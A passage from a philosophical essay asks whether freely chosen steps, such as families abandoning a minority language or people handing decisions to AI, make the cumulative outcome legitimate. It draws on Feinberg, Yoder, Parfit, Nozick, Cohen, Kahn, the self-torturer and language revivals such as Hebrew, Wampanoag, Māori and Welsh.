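The woman with the AI assistant made her own choices, but the eldest child in the market town was three, too young to consent, when the parents changed languages. The consent argument's second premise, that a voluntary step wrongs no one, therefore needs separate support for children and for people not yet born.

### Why parents may choose a child's language

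Robert Noggle's *Special Agents* points out that if anyone had the same authority over adults that parents have over children, we would call it oppression. Parental authority therefore needs a justification. Part of the justification is that parents have a duty to promote their child's interests and protect her rights, which they could hardly do without making decisions for her. Choosing her first language is one of the easier cases, because she can't wait until she is eighteen to pick one, and growing up with none would be far worse for her than any choice her parents might make.

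The same duty limits what parents may do. Parents who brought up a deaf child without sign language or usable hearing would overstep their authority, because she might never fully acquire a first language. It is harder to say whether parents may give a child one perfectly good language and withhold another.

Feinberg argued in a 1980 essay, *The Child's Right to an Open Future*, that other people can violate some of a child's rights, such as the right to choose a religion, before the child is able to use them. A two-month-old baby can't walk, but someone who cut off his legs would violate his later right to walk down the street. Feinberg thinks adults hold such rights in trust for the child, and he calls them, as a group, the right to an open future.

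It is unclear how open a child's future has to be. Millum's *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* distinguishes strong, moderate and weak readings of the right. The table applies them to language and to AI.

| Reading of the right | Parents drop the old language | Parents teach only the old language | An AI assistant makes the child's decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong: as many options as feasible | Violation, if they could have taught both | Violation | Violation |
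| Moderate: a reasonable range of options | No violation, if the new language offers enough | Violation, if the old language offers too little | Violation, if she can do little without it |
| Weak: the capacity to make decisions | No violation | No violation | Violation, if she never learns to decide |

The strong reading is too demanding, because it would require parents to teach both languages, and then a third if they could. Millum imagines a mother, Shamina, who takes a better job in another city. Her son's new school is adequate, but it has no music lessons and teaches one fewer foreign language than his old one. She has closed some options to him, but it is hard to believe that she has violated his rights.

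On the moderate reading, the couple in the market town did nothing wrong, because the majority language gives their child schooling, work and plenty of people to talk to. A family in Gapun who raised a child to speak only Taiap would be more open to blame. So the right mostly protects children's chances of leaving small languages, though it might seem to protect the languages themselves. The last families to change languages are a harder case, because their children can't learn the old language from anyone, while the children of the first families to change could still pick it up from neighbours.

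Millum doubts that Feinberg established any such right. The example of the baby is misleading, because cutting off his legs is also an assault, and it destroys a capacity instead of closing an option. The right can't rest on respect for autonomy either, because that means respecting what people decide now. If Amitabh agrees today to lend Bailu his pen, it doesn't matter that he would refuse tomorrow. A small child hasn't decided anything yet. Another of Millum's articles, *No right to an open future*, concludes that any valid claims of this kind rest on the child's interests or on other, uncontroversial rights. The market-town child would then have a complaint only if losing the language was bad for her. It may have been bad, since she could have learned both languages, but parents who make an honest mistake about what is best don't usually wrong their child.

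Even the weak reading, which few philosophers dispute, could count against the consent argument in the case of AI. Children in Oberwart could learn to make decisions in German as well as in Hungarian. But suppose a boy has an assistant from the age of four that chooses his friends, settles his quarrels and tells him what to study, and he never learns to weigh a decision himself. His parents would have wronged him even if he was happy and they meant well. Whether assistants would have this effect is a factual question, and a program that helps with homework does much less than the assistant described here.

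### The Amish school case

Three Amish fathers in New Glarus, Wisconsin, tested parental authority by limiting their children's schooling to preserve a way of life. The Amish live apart from modern society for religious reasons. State law required children to attend school until they were sixteen, but the fathers withdrew Frieda Yoder and Barbara Miller, both fifteen, and Vernon Yutzy, fourteen, after the eighth grade. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Wisconsin v. Yoder (1972)*, a county court fined each father $5. The US Supreme Court later ruled for the fathers by six votes to one, accepting that high school would threaten the Amish way of life.

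Justice William Douglas partly dissented because the majority had considered only the interests of the parents and the state. He thought the court should find out what the children wanted, since a child might want to become a pianist, an astronaut or an oceanographer. Justice Potter Stewart replied that nothing in the record showed that the children's religious beliefs differed from their parents' (Morgan, 1986, *Wisconsin v. Yoder 406 U.S. 205 (1972)*). This doesn't fully answer Douglas, because fifteen-year-olds raised in a closed community have had little chance to form other beliefs.

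Justice Byron White agreed with the result but found the case closer than the majority did. Many Amish children leave the community as adults and have to make their way outside it. He said he would have seen the case differently if the parents had refused all schooling. Feinberg sided with White because he thought two more years of school would make little difference to the children but might be crucial to the survival of the sect.

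In *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future*, Bandman (2001) finds this inconsistent. A pupil who leaves after the eighth grade may never go back, and missing those two years may end her chance of becoming an engineer or a doctor. Bandman gives no figures for how many do go back. The objection has much more force if Feinberg meant the strong reading. If he meant that children are entitled only to a reasonable range of options, he could consistently think that eight years of school were enough.

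The ruling supports the consent argument when it is applied to language. If parents may close off careers to preserve a way of life, they may presumably also give up a way of life to open careers. The ruling gives less support when the argument is applied to AI, because an Amish child who wants to leave can find schools and employers outside the community. If AI made the important decisions everywhere, a child who wanted to live differently might have nowhere to go.

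### People who would not otherwise have existed

Complaints from people born later are harder to justify. Each person develops from a particular egg and sperm, so if their parents had conceived at a slightly different time, someone else would probably have been born instead. The son of an Oberwart farmer and a German-speaking wife may wish he had grown up speaking Hungarian, but if his father had married a Hungarian speaker, he would never have existed.

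Parfit made this difficulty famous as the non-identity problem. In one of his cases, a community uses up its natural resources, and people live slightly better for two centuries and much worse after that. By then the policy has affected who met whom and when they had children, so the people who suffer would almost certainly not have existed under a more careful policy. If their lives are still worth living, it is hard to say that the policy harmed them. A generation that handed its government to AI could use the same defense against descendants who had no say in anything. Software successors could hardly complain either, since no software people would exist without the earlier steps.

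This defence covers only what people do before a child is conceived. Once a girl in Gapun has been born, she is the same girl whether her mother speaks Taiap or Tok Pisin to her. The non-identity problem may therefore apply to her complaints about her great-grandfather, who brought Tok Pisin home from a plantation, but not to her complaints about her mother. People who delegate to AI also keep making choices that affect children who are already alive.

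The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes several replies to Parfit's puzzle. David Boonin accepts that such choices are not wrong as long as the resulting lives are worth living. He thinks they seem wrong only because, in ordinary cases, people who are badly off are worse off than they would otherwise have been. But many philosophers who understand how these cases differ from ordinary ones still think it would be wrong to use up the resources.

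Others reject the assumption behind the puzzle, which Parfit puts as "what is bad must be bad for someone". In their view, a choice can be wrong because it results in less well-being overall, whoever the people turn out to be. The simplest version of this view implies that an enormous population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller one with excellent lives, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. The view also does not refute the consent argument's second premise, because it allows that a choice can be wrong without wronging anyone. A world without human influence could then be a terrible outcome of wrong choices, even though no one born into it would have a complaint about how it came about.

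A reply based on rights does challenge the premise. Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who sign a contract to conceive a child and hand it over at birth as a slave, in return for $50,000. Without the contract, they would probably have had a different child or none. The slave's life is worth living, so the couple haven't made the child worse off, but they seem to have violated its right not to be a slave. James Woodward points out that people can violate a right without leaving anyone worse off. A ticket agent who refuses to sell Smith a seat because of Smith's race wrongs him, even if the plane crashes and the refusal saves his life.

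Parfit objected that someone who is glad to be alive may in effect waive the right. Another difficulty is that a couple who are already slaves would also violate the right by having a child, yet they don't seem to do anything wrong. One answer is that Kavka's couple exploit their child for money and the enslaved couple don't. A generation that gave up its descendants' say in government for cheaper goods would resemble Kavka's couple, while a generation born after people had lost that say would be more like the enslaved couple.

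Elizabeth Harman argues that an act can harm people by putting them in a bad state, such as pain or disease, even if they would not otherwise have existed. Critics ask which states count as bad. Being unable to speak one's great-grandparents' language probably does not count, since everyone is unable to speak thousands of languages. Having no say over the rules one lives under is a more plausible example.

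Melinda Roberts argues that many non-identity cases rest on a mistake about probability. Before Kavka's couple signed the contract, the chance that they would conceive that particular child was tiny, and it would have been just as tiny if they had refused to sign and had a child anyway. Since the chances are equal and the child would be better off free, its prospects are better if they refuse. If Roberts is right, many people born after a transfer of influence to AI could say that the transfer made their prospects worse. Her argument doesn't help the farmer's son in Oberwart, who would have had no chance of existing if his father had married someone else.

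### Whether a way of life has a claim to continue

White and Feinberg gave weight to the survival of the Amish as well as to the interests of particular children. If a way of life has a claim to continue, people who abandon it might wrong their community even if they wrong none of their descendants. Charles Taylor makes the strongest case for such a claim in *The Politics of Recognition* (1992), which discusses Quebec's language laws. One law allowed English-speaking Canadians, but not French speakers or immigrants, to send their children to English-language schools. Another required businesses with more than fifty employees to operate in French.

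Taylor writes that such laws "actively seek to create members of the community" who will want to speak French in the future. He thinks that defending them as a way to keep French available to anyone who wants it, as a government might do with clean air, misses this purpose. He considers the purpose legitimate for a liberal society if it respects minorities and protects fundamental rights such as free speech, freedom of religion and due process. He doesn't count choosing the language of one's shop sign among those rights.

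Liberals such as Ronald Dworkin object that the state should not favour one view of how to live over another. Kwame Anthony Appiah accepts some collective goals, but not the goal of keeping a culture alive through indefinite future generations. According to *Multiculturalism*, which includes Taylor's essay and replies to it, Appiah worries that collective identities carry expectations about how a proper member behaves. Under the schooling law, a French-speaking girl can't go to an English school even if she would rather, partly because other people want there to be French speakers after her.

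Taylor's argument extends fairly easily to AI. A country could require schools to teach children to keep accounts and argue a case without AI, and require large firms to keep people in charge, so that in a century some people would still want to run things themselves. But Taylor is defending communities that want to survive. If most people were as indifferent to human-run institutions as the villagers of Gapun were to Kulick's dictionary, Taylor's argument would give those who still cared about them little basis for insisting that they be kept.

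Will Kymlicka defends minority cultures on the grounds that individuals need a culture to give them meaningful options. Kwantlen Polytechnic University's *The Canadian School of Thought* quotes his definition of a culture as a community that spans generations and has its own territory, institutions, language and history. His argument supports protecting a culture for people who depend on it, but not preserving it once they no longer need it. The grandchildren in the market town already have another culture that gives them meaningful options.

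Applied to AI, Kymlicka's argument depends on what options people would have left. The argument would give them little reason to insist on running the economy if they still had worthwhile work, friendships and causes. But if AI left them with hardly anything worth choosing, they would have a stronger claim to protection than most minorities do.

Jeremy Waldron replied to Kymlicka in 1992 that people need cultural materials to make sense of their choices, but that these needn't all come from one culture. A person can live well with cooking, music and moral ideas from different places. His *Tribalism and the Myth of the Framework* follows the philosopher Karl Popper in calling attempts to revive tribal solidarity futile and inauthentic once people know enough about other societies to criticise their own. On this view, people who came to prefer stories and customs made by AI would have no duty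 to keep the older ones.

In *Culture and Equality* (2001), Brian Barry argues that cultures cannot have rights, and that a group can have a valid claim only because of its members' legitimate interests. If AI deprived people of a vote that counted, Barry could therefore object on behalf of each voter, but not on behalf of the human way of life. He would also have no complaint against people who freely abandoned that way of life.

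Alan Patten takes a position between Taylor's and Barry's. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his 2014 book *Equal Recognition* asks when the decline of a culture gives its members a complaint of justice, and bases its answer on the state's duty to be neutral. He thinks people are entitled to fair conditions for keeping their culture going, but not to success. Suppose a government taxes wages but not machines, and pays for AI tutors but not for human teachers. Parents who want their children to learn from people could complain that the government had favoured AI tutors. If it treated both fairly and nearly everyone still chose AI tutors, those parents would have no complaint about the decline of human teaching.

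Most writers on cultural rights focus on minorities, but humans losing influence to AI would at first be the majority. Patten, in *Populist Multiculturalism*, argues that majorities can sometimes have cultural rights too, within strict limits. His example is a small country such as Iceland, whose citizens may feel that outside media, investment and tourism threaten their culture. He also distinguishes between a culture changing and a culture disappearing, and says a culture disappears when its members lose control over how the next generation is brought up. By that test, Gapun's culture may have changed without disappearing, since the villagers raised the children who stopped speaking Taiap. But if children learned how to talk, argue and behave mainly from AI systems that the adults around them didn't control, their community would have lost its culture even if everyone still spoke the old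 language.

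## Whether consent to every step justifies the outcome

The consent argument's third premise is that if no step wrongs anyone, the outcome is legitimate. Suppose every family in the market town chose its language freely, and none of the choices wronged anybody, including the children. The premise would then imply that nobody could object to how the town lost its language, even if everybody was sorry to lose it.

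### Nozick's principle

Nozick (1974) gives the best-known version of this idea in *Distributive Justice*: "Whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just." He is writing about property, and he compares just steps to valid inferences. If a proof starts from true premises and every inference is valid, the conclusion is true however long the proof is. Likewise, if people start with what they are entitled to and transfer it only by proper means, such as gifts and free exchange, they end with what they are entitled to.

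Nozick's example is the basketball star Wilt Chamberlain. He asks readers to start from whatever division of wealth they think fairest, such as equal shares. Chamberlain then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from every home ticket, which fans cheerfully drop into a box with his name on it. A million people come to watch that season, so he ends it with $250,000, more than anyone else has. The shares are no longer equal, but each fan was entitled to the 25 cents and preferred to spend it on watching him. People who stayed at home still have their own shares, and Nozick asks what they could complain about.

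Anyone who wants a different result has to stop the fans from paying or take the money back afterwards. Nozick concludes that no favoured pattern of wealth can last without continuous interference in people's lives. The Fraser Institute's *How Liberty Upsets Patterns* (2023) agrees and calls theories that require such a pattern incompatible with individual freedom.

The principle applies only if the steps were actually just. Nozick says that a thief can't keep his loot on the grounds that his victims could have given it to him. Similarly, the principle doesn't excuse a school that beat children for speaking Welsh, even if their families would have changed to English anyway. Every step must also be just, as every step in a logical argument must be sound. If each of a hundred steps has an independent 1 per cent chance of hiding a wrong, the chance that none of them does is only about 37 per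 cent.

### Cohen's objection

In *Justice, freedom, and market transactions*, a chapter of his 1995 book *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality*, G. A. Cohen separates the justice of a transaction from the justice of its results. Cohen complains that Nozick is so sure of his principle that he applies it without arguing for it.

A fan who pays to see Chamberlain play has agreed to very little beyond that exchange. She may not have considered the combined effect of a million such payments, or she may dislike it. Cohen argues that one reason to limit how much anyone may hold, however they came by it, is to stop them from gaining too much power over others. People who valued their equal society might prefer keeping it to watching the basketball.

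This also affects the people who stayed at home. Their shares haven't changed if a share is just a sum of money, but what they can do with that money depends partly on what other people have, since both may be bidding for the same house. Similarly, a family whose neighbours change languages can still speak its own, but to fewer people. And if a million people pay $20 a month for an AI agent, each may get good value, while the company takes in $240 million a year and gains a degree of influence over shopping that no subscriber meant to give it.

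*Just Transfer* (2005) discusses a simpler example of Cohen's. Someone sells a diamond cheaply because he and the buyer both think it is glass. Neither has cheated, but if the buyer later discovers its value and keeps it, most people would feel that something unjust had happened. A reader of the post replied that the wrong lies in keeping the stone after finding out, which is a further, unjust step. *G.A. Cohen, Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* (1998), a critical notice of Cohen's book, likewise holds that a theory of property rights can accommodate his concerns, though it doesn't explain how.

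A defender could instead restrict the principle to exchanges in which nobody is mistaken. But *Just Transfer* points out that mistakes are so common that the principle would then justify very little of what happens in real markets. It wouldn't cover Gapun either, where parents gave up Taiap much as the seller gave up his diamond, without realising what they were losing. The parents are worse off than the seller, who can at least ask for the stone back.

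### A town of a hundred families

People can also end up with a result none of them wants even when nobody is mistaken about anything. Suppose a town has 100 families who all speak an old language, and a share f of them keep it. The old language supports shared plays, jokes and festivals, which are worth 10f to every family, including those that have switched to a new language but still understand the old one. Switching also brings better-paid work, worth another 2, so a family gets 10f if it keeps the old language and 10f + 2 if it switches.

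Each time a family switches, f falls by 0.01 and the common life becomes worth 0.1 less to everybody. The family that switched gains 2 and loses 0.1, so it is 1.9 better off. The other 99 families lose 0.1 each, for a total of 9.9.

| Families that have switched | Each family that keeps the old language | Each family that has switched | All 100 families together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | – | 1,000 |
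| 1 | 9.9 | 11.9 | 992 |
| 20 | 8 | 10 | 840 |
| 50 | 5 | 7 | 600 |
| 99 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 208 |
| 100 | – | 2 | 200 |

A family gains 1.9 by switching no matter how many others have switched, so there is no tipping point. The early families are better off until the twentieth switch, which returns them to their original 10. Every later switch leaves the whole town worse off than it was at the beginning. Switching still makes sense for each remaining family, and once all have switched, everyone has 2 instead of 10.

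No family consented to the whole series of switches. Each consented only to its own switch, which left it 1.9 better off, and had no say in the other 99, which together left it 9.9 worse off.

Now suppose the new language is worth 12 to everyone once all 100 families speak it, perhaps because it opens up a much larger literature and lets the town attract good doctors. The first 99 switches bring the same gains and losses as before, and the same families consent to them. Then the last family switches and everyone has 12, which is 2 more than they started with. A real language would probably become valuable more gradually, but a community could still go through a long decline before it was better off.

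The consent is the same in this lucky town as in the unlucky one, so it can't show whether the outcome is good. But the third premise is about whether anyone has a justified complaint, so this doesn't yet refute it. The unlucky families have lost a great deal, but it isn't obvious whom they could complain about.

### The Ithaca railway

The economist Alfred Kahn described a similar problem in 1966, which he called the tyranny of small decisions. According to Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), a passenger railway was the only way to reach Ithaca, New York, reliably in all weather in the 1950s. But it was slow and uncomfortable, so people went by car, bus or plane when they could. The railway lost too much revenue and closed the line, to the dismay of its commuters. They had only ever decided how to make their next trip, never whether the line should stay open. Kahn wrote that if a hundred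 customers each choose x and their choices together produce one large result in the market, it doesn't follow that they would have voted for that result.

As a test, Kahn later proposed asking how much each resident would have pledged every year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the trains. Suppose 10,000 residents would each have pledged $20 a year to be sure of a train in a snowstorm, but bought only $5 worth of tickets. If the line cost $100,000 a year to run, it would close even though it was worth twice that to them. Kahn thought people in Ithaca would have pledged more than they spent, but his evidence was mainly how he himself would have answered.

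The railway didn't wrong its passengers by refusing to run at a loss, and they didn't wrong one another by taking the bus. They lost a service they might willingly have paid to keep because nobody offered to sell it to them. A railway could at least try selling subscriptions, but a family that would pay to keep its language alive has nobody to pay, because it needs other families to keep speaking the language.

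### Harms too small to notice

In a real town, people might not notice a loss as small as 0.1. Parfit argues in *Reasons and Persons* that a harm can matter even if nobody notices it. He imagines a thousand torturers, each of whom used to turn a switch a thousand times on a machine attached to one victim. Then each instead presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. It would be absurd to conclude that the torturers now do nothing wrong. Parfit holds that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody on its own.

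This challenges a different part of the consent argument. If switching languages is wrong as part of a set of acts, the consent argument is mistaken to assume that a voluntary step wrongs no one. But Parfit's torturers know what they are doing together and have no good reason to do it. The couple in the market town had their child's schooling to consider, and parents in Gapun didn't know that the language was at risk. A company would be somewhat closer to Parfit's case if it replaced its staff for a trivial saving, knowing the combined effect of many such decisions.

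Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagines a man wearing a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 (off) to 1,000. Once a week he may try out different settings. He must then either stay at the setting he was on or go up by one and receive $10,000, and he can never go back down. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so he goes up by one every week. After about nineteen years he has $10 million, and is in so much pain that he would return all of it to have the device switched off.

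Nobody else's choices affect the self-torturer, and he knew from the start what the high settings were like. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, notes that the self-torturer prefers every setting to the one below it, yet prefers the lowest to the highest. One possible reply is that he underestimates the harm of the steps. If the pain at the top outweighs $10 million, the average step must do more than $10,000 worth of damage, whether he feels it or not. White thinks instead that the self-torturer could reasonably take the money for any one step offered on its own, so his mistake must lie in how he handles the series.

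Quinn's solution is for the man to decide in advance where to stop and then stop there. White objects that this can't explain what is wrong with someone who never made a plan and went all the way to 1,000. White would instead judge each choice by the plan it would have been reasonable to make at the outset, even if the man never made one. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, point out that the man's aim, a life without too much pain, is vague. No single turn of the dial defeats it, just as no single afternoon's work is essential to writing a book. They conclude that his conduct as a whole can be irrational when none of his choices is. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, replies that their argument doesn't work for the self-torturer.

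The self-torturer has nobody to blame except perhaps whoever supplied the device, so his case doesn't directly refute the third premise. But it weakens a natural reason for believing it, that a series can't have a fault that all of its steps lack. If Tenenbaum and Raffman are right, a series of choices can be irrational even when no single choice in it is, and someone who thinks justice is different has to explain why. White's suggestion would also help the woman with the AI assistant. The next handover will nearly always save her time, so she would learn more by asking how much she would have agreed to hand over if she had planned it all on the first day.

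### What the defender can say

A defender can accept all this and still deny that the unlucky families have a complaint. People often harm others without wronging them, as a baker may do by opening a better shop and ruining the one across the street. In *On Liberty*, Mill says that whoever succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination gains from other people's loss, but that the losers have no right to protection unless the winner used means such as force or fraud. Perhaps a family that loses 0.1 when its neighbours switch is in the same position as the baker who lost business.

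But Mill allows such harm because he thinks people in general are better off if competitors don't have to worry about harming their rivals. When the new baker takes the old one's customers, they get better or cheaper bread, which makes up for at least some of the old baker's loss. In the unlucky town, nobody receives what the 99 families lose. With each switch, one family gains 1.9 and the others lose 9.9, so Mill's reason for allowing the harm doesn't apply.

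The reply that no one is owed other people's participation is harder to answer. In Nozick's story about marriage, Z had no claim on the people who preferred to marry someone else. If families had a right to their neighbours' conversation, the second-last speaker of a language would be obliged to stay in town and talk to the last one. The unlucky families therefore can't reasonably complain about one another, even though each is 8 worse off.

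People who consented to their own steps may still have a complaint against whoever set the terms. In the market town, someone decided that the school would teach only in the majority language. If the authorities knew that nearly everyone wanted the old language to survive, and could easily have helped but did nothing, parents could object to that without claiming any right over their neighbours. The defender could count the authorities' inaction as one more step, but would then have to show that it wronged no one, and the families' consent to their own switches can't show that. So the third premise is most plausible where nobody could offer people a joint choice, as was probably true in Gapun when its men first brought Tok Pisin home. It is much less plausible for AI, because existing governments could offer one, and researchers have warned them.

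The defender's other reply is that preventing the outcome would also override people's consent. A town that fined families for switching languages would be punishing them for how they spoke at home. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Nozick wrote in 2001 that a society should use force only to make people respect one another's negative rights, meaning rights against interference. On that view, keeping a language going for the neighbours' sake may be admirable, but nobody may force people to do it.

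Suppose the town charges each family 2 for switching. A family would lose 0.1 by switching instead of gaining 1.9, so nobody would switch. The charge would save the unlucky town, but it would also keep the lucky town from reaching 12. The families couldn't tell from experience which town they lived in, because the two are identical until the last switch. An official who set the charge without asking them would be gambling with their lives, even with good intentions.

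### Putting the whole change to a vote

Nozick doubts that people could preserve a pattern of wealth through voluntary restraint. They would all have to want it more than anything else, know which of their own actions would upset it, and coordinate with strangers far away. He means this as an objection to the pattern, but it also implies that when people can't coordinate to keep something, losing it is poor evidence that they didn't want it.

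A vote could provide the missing coordination. Suppose the 100 families had to choose at the start between all keeping the old language and all switching. If they knew what each choice led to, they would vote unanimously to keep it in the unlucky town and to switch in the lucky one. A unanimous vote would also answer the complaint about overriding consent, since every family would have agreed to the rule that bound it, as Odysseus agreed to be tied to the mast.

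Real communities are seldom unanimous. Suppose the better-paid work is worth 2 to sixty families and 12 to the other forty. If everyone switched, each family would end with only that amount, so at the start the town would vote 60 to 40 to keep the old language. If a simple majority can prohibit switching, the prohibition passes. If a prohibition needs two-thirds, it fails, and the families switch one at a time until the language is gone. If permission to switch needs two-thirds, everyone keeps the language. Requiring a larger majority therefore favours whatever happens when a vote fails. For AI that is usually adoption, because companies can generally use a new system unless a law forbids it.

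The result also depends on who can vote. If fifty families who had always spoken the new language moved in and voted for it, the same town would favour switching by 90 to 60. Oberwart had many such newcomers after the war, and it isn't obvious that they should have been excluded from deciding the town's future. Young children and people not yet born would have no vote under any of these rules. A country could also hold a fair referendum on AI, decide to keep people in charge of its companies, and then lose business to countries that decided otherwise, as the accountant would have lost clients to her rivals.

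The disadvantage of an early vote is that people don't know what they are voting on. Living Economics' *The Tyranny of Small Decisions* describes a hypothetical being from outer space who, 75 years ago, offers people a 200-horsepower vehicle that will bring harms including 40,000 deaths a year, global warming and suburban sprawl. They might well have refused. But no real government could have put that question on a ballot, because nobody knew what the harms would be. A fair ballot would also have had to list benefits that nobody had thought of.

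Voters know more if they wait, but by then their interests have changed. Suppose the unlucky town first votes when 99 families have switched, and it must decide whether the last one may switch too. If it does, each of the others would lose 0.1. They could vote 99 to 1 to make it keep a language that none of them still uses at home, so they can keep enjoying what little is left of the old common life. The family would then have 0.1 instead of 2. The town's total would still be higher, at 208 instead of 200, which is a good reason not to judge such votes by the total.

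Voters in the lucky town could make the opposite mistake. Halfway through, the families that have switched have 7 and the rest have 5, so everyone is worse off than at the start. Voters who judged by their experience so far would probably stop the change and never learn that it would have left them with 12.

Voting on every step separately does not help much either. A council that votes each month on whether to automate one more office is in the self-torturer's position, and it could approve every proposal unanimously without any member wanting an automated town hall. To avoid this, it would have to decide at some point how many offices people should keep running, and then reject any proposal that would leave fewer, even if it would save money.

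Some agreements can work without binding dissenters. Suppose the work is again worth 2 to everyone, and sixty families sign a pledge to keep the old language that takes effect only if all sixty sign. The other forty switch. Each signatory gets 6, which is less than the original 10 but more than the 2 it would get if everyone switched. Without the condition, each family would rather leave the pledge to the other 59, since it could then switch and get 7.9. Nozick could hardly object to such a contract. The forty who stay out do best, with 8 each, so the difficulty is finding sixty families willing to sign.

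When a vote binds a minority, it matters whether the losers can try again. If a country votes to keep human judges for ten years, people who wanted AI judges can campaign for a different result next time. If it votes to hand its government to AI permanently, those who voted against lose any means of reversing the decision. A majority's right to decide how a country is governed for now doesn't obviously include a right to give away everyone else's say in how it is governed later.

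## When a loss cannot be undone

An irreversible vote is only one thing that can make a loss permanent. The knowledge may be gone or survive only in a form nobody can use. Recovery may also be possible but require too many resources, or nobody may want it any more.

| What prevents recovery | Example | What recovery would take |
|---|---|---|
| The knowledge is gone | The original languages of Tasmania | Nothing would be enough |
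| The knowledge survives but no one can use it | Wampanoag, a language of Massachusetts, before 1993 | Years of study by people who want it back |
| Recovery would cost too much | Irish as the everyday language of all Ireland | Millions of people changing how they talk |
| No one wants it any more | Taiap among many of Gapun's villagers | A change of heart while fluent speakers are alive |

European visitors wrote down words from Tasmania's languages, but too little grammar for people to rebuild any of them. Aboriginal Tasmanians now use palawa kani, a real language that they assembled from the surviving words of several languages, though their ancestors did not speak it.

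Nearly every child in Ireland studies Irish at school. In the 2022 census, about 1.87 million people said they could speak it, but only about 72,000 spoke it daily outside education. The country has Irish teachers, dictionaries and an Irish-language television channel, so a full return to Irish is possible. But millions of people would have to argue, joke and do their jobs in a language they speak much less well than English.

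Some losses could be undone with bearable effort, but nobody wants to undo them. They aren't strictly irreversible, but they can last as long as losses that are, and they tend to become irreversible. If young people in Gapun don't want to learn Taiap, recovering the language becomes harder each time an old speaker dies, until only Kulick's dictionary and notes are left.

### Languages that came back

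Hebrew is the only language to have gone from having no native speakers to being the main language of a country. Jews had stopped using it for everyday conversation by about 200 CE, but they went on praying, writing letters and debating law in it, and many could therefore still read it in the 1880s. Eliezer Ben-Yehuda, a journalist who moved to Jerusalem in 1881, raised his son to speak only Hebrew. Schools in the Jewish farming settlements then taught in it, and immigrants who spoke Yiddish, Arabic or Ladino needed a common language. By about 1917, some 34,000 of the 85,000 Jews in Palestine gave Hebrew as their main language. The British made it an official language in 1922, and about nine million people speak it today.

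Revived Hebrew differs from the old language, partly because most of the early revivers spoke Yiddish or another European language, which influenced their pronunciation, idioms and sentence structure. The linguist Ghil'ad Zuckermann considers the result so mixed that he calls it "Israeli". The revival also contributed to other losses, as many families gave up Yiddish or Ladino for Hebrew.

The Wampanoag had much less to start with. Their last fluent speaker had died about 150 years before Jessie Little Doe Baird co-founded a project to revive the language in 1993. Cultural Survival attributes the language's loss to colonisation, forced conversion, laws against using it and schooling, so the assimilation was hardly voluntary. But the missionary John Eliot had printed a Bible in Wampanoag in the 1660s, and many Wampanoag had learned to write. Constantine (2026), in *Language Reclamation*, points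 out that their petitions contain words for relatives and land that the missionary texts could not have supplied. Baird trained as a linguist and used related languages to help work out the grammar.

According to The Saturday Evening Post's *Bringing a Language Back from the Dead* (2025), the project's dictionary has grown to more than 10,000 words and at least 500 students have taken classes. Baird's daughter Mae, born in 2004, was the first native speaker in over a century. But after three decades of work, Baird thinks only about nine people know the language well enough to help others learn it. No one alive had heard it spoken when the work began, so its pronunciation has been reconstructed. The linguist Leanne Hinton doubts that everyone in a community will ever again speak a language like this. She expects a few people in each generation to become specialists who give others the chance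 to learn.

Māori campaigners in New Zealand still had elders who spoke their language, te reo Māori. The campaigners petitioned parliament in 1972, and the first *kōhanga reo*, or language nest, opened in 1982. Fluent speakers, many of them grandparents at first, speak Māori while looking after small children there, so the children can learn the language even if their parents don't speak it. Māori became an official language in 1987, and by 2023 there were 480 nests and 119 Māori-medium schools, according to 1News (2023).

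The number of people who can hold a conversation in Māori rose from 185,955 in 2018 to 213,849 in 2023 (Waatea News, *15% reo speaker rise done over generations*, 2024). The 2023 figure is 4.3 per cent of New Zealanders. *More than 200,000 people can hold conversation in Te Reo Maori* (Paewai, 2024) reports concern that growth has slowed as a share of the population. But Kirikowhai Mikaere, who works on Māori population data, told RNZ (2024) that the number of speakers is a better guide than the percentage, because the Māori population has grown quickly and census methods have changed.

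Neither figure shows how many people grew up with the language. Lane (2023), in *First and second language speakers in the revitalisation of te reo Māori*, explains that the census question covers only whether someone can hold a conversation. Recordings show that younger speakers pronounce some vowels more like English ones, and the language has gained words such as *rorohiko* ("electric brain") for computer. According to *State of Te Reo Māori*, many people who support the language aren't learning or using it, and there are concerns about keeping pupils in Māori-medium education.

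Welsh never lost its native speakers, but it is hard to tell whether it is recovering. The census count of speakers fell from 582,400 in 2001 to 562,000 in 2011 and 538,300 in 2021. Warburton (2026) notes in *Welsh language policy should focus on Y Fro Gymraeg* that the 2021 figure, 17.8 per cent of the population, is the lowest share ever recorded. But the Welsh Government's *Welsh language data from the Annual Population Survey* estimates 843,700 speakers, or 27.3 per cent, for the year to March 2026.

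Those two totals aren't comparable, because the census is compulsory and people fill in the form themselves, while the survey is voluntary and uses interviewers. The trends differ too. *Number of Welsh speakers in Wales falls for the second year* (Price, 2026) reports that the survey estimate rose from 731,000 in 2010 to 896,300 in 2023 before falling. The government treats the census as its main source, so the safest conclusion is that policy has slowed the decline but may not have reversed it.

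Schools have also changed who speaks Welsh and where. In the survey, 47.7 per cent of children aged 3 to 15 could speak it, more than in any other age group, though that share has generally fallen since 2019. Cardiff now has slightly more speakers than Gwynedd, in the north-west, although 77 per cent of people in Gwynedd speak Welsh. Only 53 per cent of all speakers use it every day. In December 2026 ministers opened a consultation on a new draft strategy, described in the Welsh Government's *Miliwn a Mwy*. They want at least a million speakers, and propose that half of all Year 1 pupils attend Welsh-medium schools by 2050.

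The Wampanoag revival shows that texts can partly make up for having no living speakers, though the work takes decades. Schools and political power can get large numbers of people to learn a language, but it is harder to give them a reason to speak it to each other when they all share another one. Hebrew had an unusual advantage because many of the immigrants had no other common language.

### Skills that disappeared by accident

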